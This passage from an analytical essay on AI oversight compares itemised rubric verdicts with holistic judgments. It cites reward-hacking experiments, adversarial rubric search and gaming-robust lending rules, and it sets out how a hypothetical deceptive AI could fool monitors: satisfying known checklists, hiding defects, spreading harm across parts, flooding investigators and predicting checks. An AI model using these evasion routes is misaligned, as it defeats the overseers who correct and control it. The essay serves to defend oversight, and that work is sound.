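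This run is the best evidence here that an overall score is harder to exploit than a sum of itemised scores, because both models trained equally long and the same outside judge graded them. But the overall judge also saw the checklist, so its scores weren't fully independent of it. The earlier experiment on mathematics answers used an overall judge without a checklist but had no itemised judge for comparison.

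Whether rubric training appears to help can depend on whether its criteria came from the benchmark used to test it. Motwani and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench, using 13 general criteria built from the benchmark's own rubrics. Ordinary rubric training improved the score on the physicians' consensus criteria by 7.5%, and their own method improved it by 25.4%. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used training criteria from elsewhere and found that ordinary rubric training halved the score on criteria of this kind. The models trained on HealthBench's criteria may have learned more of what physicians want, or they may only have learned to satisfy these particular criteria. Because their training drew on HealthBench, the benchmark can't show which explanation is right.

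Overall judges may also disagree. In science, two outside judges compared answers from the model trained on the sum with answers from the untrained model, without seeing a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 pairs and the untrained one in 3. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the trained model in 15 pairs and the untrained one in 151. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges gave completeness different weight. An overseer who took either verdict as correct would have unknowingly chosen how to weigh completeness against focus.

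### How far the results apply to endorsement

The itemised judges in these experiments answered small questions, but they read the model's whole answer first and often graded every criterion at once. A reviewer who sees only one of the pension fund's twelve changes knows far less. The experiments therefore test what happens when an overseer adds up answers to small questions, but not what happens when the overseer also hides most of the case from each judge.

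Compensation also depends on adding the scores together. If any one of the fund's reviewers can block the plan, eleven enthusiastic approvals can't make up for a refusal. Ought used a similar rule when it endorsed a claim only if every step passed. Such a rule prevents compensation, but it doesn't help when each change is acceptable and the harm comes from their interaction. It also works better for deciding whether to allow a plan than for training an AI. An AI learns little when nearly all its proposals fail, so designers have a reason to give partial credit, and partial credit across several items makes compensation possible again.

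Unlike a fixed formula applied to a flat checklist, whoever combines the answers in a tree of questions can ask a further question when a reply looks odd, and can decide that one answer outweighs all the rest. Rubric experiments probably understate what a careful person could do when combining answers, and they don't measure how errors build up over many levels.

Nearly all the judges were AI models. On HealthBench's consensus criteria, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 on a measure of agreement with individual physicians, compared with 0.65 for the average physician, so it is a fair stand-in for a physician on ordinary answers. These scores don't show that a physician would miss the same faults as an AI judge after a model had trained against a judge for hundreds of steps.

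The largest gap in this evidence is that optimising for a score is different from planning to deceive. The medical model drifted towards long answers because they earned marks, and any reader would notice their length. A deceptive AI would have a reason to avoid such an obvious sign. It could also satisfy a known checklist without long training. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the medical criteria into the untrained model's instructions, the panel's rubric score rose from 0.25 to 0.75. In the run with the weak judge, where the model never saw the criteria, training raised the score only to 0.38. The model was instructed to remain truthful, so its high score isn't evidence of deception, but it shows how much a model gains from knowing what the judge will check.

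In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use something closer to a deliberate adversary. An AI attacker tries to write a seriously flawed answer that earns full marks under the rubric. A second AI confirms the flaw, and a third revises the rubric until the answer loses marks. The cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, a rubric gave full marks to an answer that named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia.

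The revised rubrics picked the better of two existing answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the question. The figure was 72.8% when the system wrote trial answers without trying to get full marks for bad ones, so searching for exploits improved the rubrics more than trial answers alone did. Accuracy on existing answers is only indirect evidence of how many attacks a revised rubric would stop.

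The search also tested only attacks on the itemised score. The attacker tried to satisfy the checklist, while the AI that confirmed defects judged each answer as a whole. An attack counted only if that judge confirmed the defect, so the attacker had to point the defect out and had no reason to hide it. If a deceptive AI could satisfy the checklist and also hide the defect from the judge, the procedure would record a failed attack and leave the rubric unchanged.

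## Whether security or accuracy should decide which verdict counts

When the reviewers and the trustee disagree about a plan, the pension fund could follow whichever verdict has the better record on ordinary plans. The alternative is to follow the verdict that is harder to exploit, even if that one makes more everyday mistakes. The argument for this alternative has three premises:

1. A capable optimiser will aim at whichever verdict counts.
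2. Accuracy on ordinary cases doesn't predict errors on cases that an adversary has chosen.
3. A false endorsement costs more than a false rejection.

None of the three is true without qualification, and even together they don't quite establish the conclusion.

### Whether anything aims at the verdict

The first premise is most likely to hold in training, as the rubric experiments showed. When the verdict only decides whether an action is allowed, whether the premise holds depends on the AI. A system that never learns which of its plans passed, and has nothing to gain or lose from the result, will do little to exploit either verdict.

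A deceptive AI will try to exploit whichever verdict has authority and can ignore the other. If the fund gives a verdict authority because of its good record, it also gives the AI a reason to exploit that verdict, so the record may not last.

Lenders face the same problem. In Kenya, apps decide who gets a small loan by analysing how applicants use their phones. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) retells a Bloomberg story about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for months. He worked out the lender's algorithm, took $30,000 in one day and vanished. A good repayment record up to the day before would not have warned the lender.

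### Accuracy before and after people game a rule

Björkegren and colleagues wanted decision rules that would still work once people knew them. In their model, each person has some natural behaviour x, such as the number of texts they send in a week, and a rule that rewards each unit of behaviour by an amount β. Changing one's behaviour has a cost, which rises with the square of the change and which the matrix C describes. The person therefore shifts to

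x* = x + C⁻¹β,

which means that people move furthest where the reward is high and the change is cheap. Ordinary regression chooses β to fit x. The robust method chooses β to fit x*, the behaviour people will show once the rule is in force.

In one simulation, the behaviour that best predicted the right decision was also the easiest to fake. The squared errors were:

| Rule | On the data used to fit it | Once people respond to it |
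|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Regression refitted to the gamed data | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Robust rule | 7.27 | 6.86 |

Repeated refitting didn't help, and after a thousand rounds the error still swung between about 1,100 and 8,400. The researchers picked the settings to show how much harm gaming can do, so the size of the errors means little. But anyone who compared the rules on the original data would have chosen the wrong one.

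Their field experiment, first reported in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), tested the idea on 1,557 people in Kenya. Participants installed an app that recorded their phone use. In some weeks it offered them up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed from this data that they were high earners, and in others it rewarded them for seeming intelligent or active. Beforehand, the researchers had paid people to change one behaviour at a time, to learn how easy each was to fake. Calls were about 17 times as costly to manipulate as texts. The standard rule for income deducted 0.395 cents for every text sent, while the robust rule deducted 0.107 cents and relied mostly on calls.

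Across all three traits, the typical prediction error, in dollars of payment, was:

| Conditions | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for seeming a certain way | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| People knew the reward but not the rule | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| People knew both | 4.93 | 4.31 |

The standard rule was five cents better on ordinary data and 62 cents worse once people could see it. This supports a modest form of the second premise, that a ranking by ordinary accuracy can reverse under manipulation. But the rules were weak predictors to begin with, since phone use explained only about 2% of the differences in income. When people saw the income rule, their calls and texts mostly changed in the direction that paid, but the changes were too noisy to distinguish from chance. People earning a few dollars a week were also unlikely to search for exploits as thoroughly as a capable AI would.

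The experiment also doesn't show that accuracy is irrelevant to security. A trustee who can't tell good plans from bad ones in ordinary cases is unlikely to do so when an adversary has written the plan, and in the rubric experiments the stronger judge was also much harder to fool. Accuracy is necessary for security but isn't enough, so the overseer has to measure security separately. The overseer could adapt the Kenyan method by paying people to get harmful plans past each route and measuring how much effort it takes.

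Rough measurements of the cost of faking may be good enough. In their online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) estimated these costs from answers to hypothetical questions instead of from their experiment. The answers overstated the cost of manipulating outgoing texts about a hundredfold. According to their model, a rule for income based on these answers would still achieve about four fifths of the improvement that the experimental costs made possible. For intelligence, though, neither set of costs would have improved the rule much. These improvements are predictions rather than field results.

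### What each kind of mistake costs

The pension-fund plan fits the third premise because the fund can reconsider a plan it refused but may never regain the power to reverse its trades.

Refusing a proposal can also do harm. Suppose the bank holding the fund's cash is about to fail, and the AI proposes moving the cash today. A trustee who refuses because she suspects a trick may lose the fund more money than most bad plans would. A deceptive AI might even want a refusal if it already benefits from a weakness in the fund's systems and the proposed plan would fix that weakness. A measure of security that counts only false endorsements would miss the AI's success in such a case. One answer is to require endorsement for leaving things as they are whenever someone has pointed to a danger in doing so.

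In training, a false rejection teaches the model to avoid something good, which slows its progress. A false endorsement is usually worse because it reinforces whatever fooled the judge.

### How likely deception has to be

Suppose all three premises are true. The overseer should still prefer the more secure verdict only if its extra security is worth more than the accuracy it gives up. Let q be the chance that a proposal is a deceptive AI's attempt to get something harmful approved. A route makes errors at rate a on ordinary proposals and at rate v on deceptive ones, and those errors cost c and C respectively. The expected loss per proposal is

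L = (1 − q)·a·c + q·v·C.

Take the imaginary routes X and Y again, with their ordinary error rates of 3% and 8%. This time the deceptive AI has studied the route it faces, so its harmful proposals succeed far more often than before: 60% of the time against X and 20% against Y. These numbers are invented, and neither route stands for the decomposed or the holistic verdict. Y has the lower expected loss when

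q / (1 − q) > (0.08 − 0.03)c / (0.60 − 0.20)C = 0.125 × c/C.

If the two kinds of error cost the same, the fund should prefer Y once q exceeds about 11%. If a false endorsement costs 100 times as much as the other error, the threshold falls to about 0.12%, or one proposal in 800.

Accuracy therefore matters more when deception is rare, but how rare it has to be depends on the stakes. If one proposal in a hundred is harmful and both kinds of error cost the same, the expected loss is 0.036c with X and 0.081c with Y, so X is better. With the hundredfold cost, the losses are 0.63c and 0.28c, and Y is clearly better. The fund needs only a rough idea of whether q is above or below the threshold, but even that may be difficult to get when the threshold is one in 800.

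The formula treats q as fixed, but a deceptive AI might write sound plans for years and cheat only when a great deal is at stake. An average over all proposals would then make the important ones look safer than they are. This is a reason to use different rules for different decisions. The fund could let the more accurate verdict settle routine matters that it can undo, and the more secure one settle anything it can't undo. The overseer would have to sort the decisions, because a deceptive AI would label its own plans "routine" if it could.

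Too much suspicion can also lead to bad decisions. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* reports an experiment in which managers could base their policies on the prices in a market that others might be trying to manipulate. When manipulators were present, the managers made too little use of the information in the prices. Even when there was no manipulation, suspecting it led them to worse policies. The trustees could likewise discard good advice from an honest AI, so the ordinary error rate a should include the mistakes their suspicion causes.

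The fund should commit to a rule in advance and be slow to change it, whichever rule it chooses. Suppose it gives authority to Y, and an AI that can't beat Y stops trying. After five quiet years, someone will point out that X would have been right more often and propose switching. That record would be accurate, but it would come from a period when nobody had a reason to attack X. Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information* describes a similar temptation in scoring people. A designer who can commit to a rule gives manipulable data less weight than would seem best once the data are in. Björkegren and colleagues also warn that fitting a standard rule to data collected under a robust rule may undo the robustness.

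### A judge who refuses everything

An obvious objection to ranking verdicts by security is that a judge who refuses every proposal would come first, although she is useless.

If all ordinary proposals are good, she is wrong about every one of them (a = 100%, v = 0). With one deceptive proposal in a hundred and the hundredfold cost, the formula gives her an expected loss of 0.99c, more than with X or Y. The objection therefore refutes the rule "always follow the most secure verdict", but not the weaker claim that security can outweigh a moderate loss of accuracy.

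In some circumstances she would be the best judge available. With the same costs, refusing everything beats relying on Y alone once q passes about 4.4%. At that point the fund should stop taking proposals from this AI, so a better rule about verdicts would be of little use.

### Defining a right answer and deciding what to do

A more philosophical objection is that security can't supply the standard of correctness, because measuring security already requires one. A false endorsement is one that a fully informed overseer would reject. If somebody holds that the right answer is whatever HCH would say, then HCH never endorses anything falsely, and calling it insecure makes no sense.

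The objection is correct about definitions, but an overseer also needs a procedure for deciding, which can differ from the definition. A utilitarian may believe that consequences make an act right and still advise people to keep their promises without calculating, because people calculate badly and in their own favour. Similarly, the fund could define a good plan as one that a fully informed trustee would accept after long reflection, and still follow the reviewers day to day if real trustees proved too easy to charm. It could also do the reverse, using the ideal tree of questions as the definition and an actual trustee as the best available procedure.

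A comment under *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* makes much the same distinction between a "target" and "hitting the target". The target is a definition of good behaviour that a system could in principle learn, regardless of how reliably or securely it does so. Hitting the target means learning that behaviour robustly, and above all not producing a system that powerfully pursues something else. The commenter had been optimistic about Christiano's scheme mainly because it offered a new way to define the target, but had since come to think that the whole effort would most likely fail because of the difficulty of hitting it.

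The view that security matters only to the procedure is nearly right. It fails when a definition includes something the adversary controls. Suppose the fund defined a good plan as one that the trustee would accept after a week with the AI's explanation. The AI could then make a plan good by explaining it persuasively, which is absurd. A definition based on HCH runs the same risk if the AI's text goes into the tree, because a corrupted tree's answer would count as right. So it is fair to ask, for any definition, whether an adversary could change what counts as right by choosing what the idealised judge reads.

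Some clear cases are enough to ask this question, without a complete theory of what is right. The trustees may disagree about how to weigh cost against speed, but all of them would refuse to give up reversals without knowing it. If a definition approves that plan when the AI presents it well, the definition is flawed. Testers can measure the security of real judges in the same way, by planting undisputed harms. Their results will be weaker evidence about harms that people can't yet recognise or agree on, which are the ones the overseer most needs help with.

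### When the people answering want a certain result

So far the judges have been honest and only the AI has tried to manipulate the verdict. Dietrich and List, in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), consider groups whose own members may lie. In their example, a committee must grant tenure if and only if a candidate is good at both teaching and research. Its three members believe the following:

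| | Good at teaching | Good at research | Deserves tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

With premise-based voting, the committee votes on teaching and on research and derives the tenure decision from those results, so the candidate gets tenure. With conclusion-based voting, each member votes only on tenure, and the candidate doesn't get it. Premise-based voting resembles the decomposed verdict, and conclusion-based voting resembles a panel of holistic judges.

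Now suppose that member 3 cares only about keeping this candidate out. Under premise-based voting, she can succeed by voting against the candidate's research, even though she thinks it is good. She gains nothing by lying under conclusion-based voting, because her honest vote is already a no. Dietrich and List conclude that premise-based voting is more open to manipulation.

They also mention an accuracy argument for premise-based voting, which is more likely to reach the right conclusion if each member is right about each premise more often than not and certain independence assumptions hold. This advantage isn't uniform, so the committee isn't a simple case of accuracy against security. Suppose each of the three members independently judges each premise correctly 70% of the time. A candidate who deserves tenure gets it 61% of the time with premise-based voting and 49% of the time with conclusion-based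 voting. But even when every member is honest, premise-based voting also produces more false endorsements. A good teacher who is poor at research wrongly gets tenure 17% of the time with premise-based voting and 11% of the time with conclusion-based voting.

Whether members lie when they can depends on what they want. Someone who cares only that the committee reaches the right finding on each premise has no reason to lie under premise-based voting, and the fund's twelve reviewers are presumably like that. Dietrich and List prove that if members care only about the outcome and all vote in the way that serves them best, both methods give the same decision, because those against tenure can vote no on every premise and those in favour can vote yes.

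That result matters when copies of the AI answer the subquestions. If the AI is deceptive, its copies care about the outcome, so splitting the plan into twelve questions for them would protect the fund no better than asking them for one overall verdict.

Dietrich and List also prove an impossibility theorem. It applies when the propositions are logically connected, as in the tenure case, and when the method must:

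- accept any consistent set of opinions from the members;
- always return a complete and consistent set of findings;
- leave every open proposition capable of going either way;
- offer no opening for manipulation.

Only a dictatorship, in which one member's opinions become the group's, meets all four conditions. Conclusion-based voting avoids dictatorship by making no findings on the premises, so a group that uses it can't collectively explain its decision.

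The theorem is about members misreporting what they believe, which a dictator has no need to do, so it does not show that a single trustee is safer from a deceptive AI. Such an AI acts earlier, by influencing what she believes. It might give her a forty-page explanation that leaves out the one-hour limit, and Dietrich and List's model does not cover that.

### Requiring both verdicts

The fund could avoid choosing between the verdicts by adopting a plan only if both routes endorse it. With the invented figures, a harmful proposal would get past both X and Y 12% of the time if their errors were independent (0.60 × 0.20), and 20% of the time if their errors overlapped completely. The rate can't be higher than 20%, because anything that passes both also passes Y, and the AI can get a harmful proposal past Y at most 20% of the time.

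Requiring approval from both X and Y leads to more refusals. If all the ordinary errors are independent false rejections, the fund would turn down 1 − 0.97 × 0.92, or 10.8%, of good plans. With one deceptive proposal in a hundred and the hundredfold cost, the expected loss is about 0.23c, compared with 0.28c for Y alone. But if every harmful proposal that fools Y also fools X, while the ordinary errors stay independent, the loss rises to 0.31c. The fund would then do better with Y alone, because adding X would reject more good plans without stopping any more harmful ones.

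The decomposed and holistic verdicts may fail in different ways, since the decomposed verdict is weak against harm spread across the parts and the holistic verdict is weak against misleading presentation. To pass both, an AI needs a plan whose parts each look harmless and an explanation that keeps the trustee from seeing their combined effect. But a capable AI can work on both at once, as it did with the twelve changes and the missing time limit. A false statement about the desk's speed could also fool both the reviewer and the trustee if they both took it from the AI. The fund can make such shared errors less likely by having the two get their facts separately.

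The protection disappears if a plan refused by one route can be appealed to the other. With X and Y, a harmful proposal would then succeed 68% of the time if the errors were independent, and up to 80% if the two routes were vulnerable to different proposals. This arrangement may arise unintentionally. If the reviewers often refuse sound plans for literal-minded reasons, the trustees will want a power to overrule them, and each time they use it, the AI gets a second chance. A power to block plans that the other route has approved doesn't give the AI that chance.

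### Disagreement as a reason to investigate

A refusal need not be final. The fund can suspend a plan when the verdicts differ and find out why. Suppose it receives 10,000 proposals, of which 100 are harmful, and the errors of X and Y are independent:

| | Harmful proposals | Good proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Both endorse | 12 | 8,835 |
| Only X endorses | 48 | 768 |
| Only Y endorses | 8 | 273 |
| Neither endorses | 32 | 24 |

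The verdicts differ on 1,097 proposals, and 56 of these, about 5%, are harmful. That is about five times the rate among all proposals. If only the easily fooled X endorses a proposal, the chance that it is harmful is about 6%, compared with 3% if only Y does.

If investigators always reached the right answer, the fund would still let 12 harmful proposals through, but it would wrongly refuse only 24 good ones, compared with 1,065 if every disagreement ended in refusal. It would have to pay for an inquiry into one proposal in nine.

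An inquiry can also combine the strengths of the two routes. If the trustee feels uneasy but can't say why, she can turn her unease into narrow questions, such as who could stop a trade half an hour after somebody places it. If a reviewer finds something odd about the desk, the trustee can consider what it means for the whole plan. The AI shouldn't explain the disagreement, since that would give it another chance to persuade.

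A deceptive AI could respond by causing disagreements on purpose. A flood of harmless but puzzling plans would exhaust the investigators, who might start approving cases without examining them properly. The 12 harmful proposals that both routes endorse are a worse problem, because no disagreement draws attention to them. Spot-checking one in twenty of the proposals that both endorse would add 442 inquiries and find, on average, fewer than one harmful plan.

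### Keeping one verdict out of training

If the training reward combines both verdicts, the overseer has no independent check left. The overseer could instead base the reward on one verdict and use the other only to decide whether to deploy the model or carry out its plans. The second verdict would then keep much of its value as evidence.

It isn't obvious which verdict to hold back from training. Rewarding the model with the more secure verdict gives it fewer false endorsements to learn from, but holding that verdict back gives the overseer a better chance of catching whatever the model has learned. No published experiment seems to have compared the two arrangements.

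The separation can also fail without anyone feeding the second verdict into the reward. Suppose a developer rejects each model that fails the check and trains another. If each faulty model has a 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 89%. The developer has then searched by trial and error for a model that beats the check. After a failed check, the developer should change the training method and, if possible, use a new check.

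The AI may also be able to predict a check that it has never faced. Garcia Bourrée et al. (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing Using Prior Knowledge*, show that an online platform can easily fool a regulator who audits it for fairness using public reference data. They also set out conditions under which the auditor's own knowledge of the truth prevents this. A trustee who takes her questions from a published manual is in a similar position to the auditor with public data. She would do better to draw on things she knows about the fund that the AI has had no chance to learn.

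Björkegren and colleagues object to "security through obscurity" because secrecy of this kind rarely lasts. A lender's hidden rule may seem to work until someone deciphers it. Their robust rule did somewhat better than the standard one even while both were secret, and its advantage grew when the researchers revealed both. The verdict to hold back should therefore be one that would still be hard to exploit if the AI found out how it worked.
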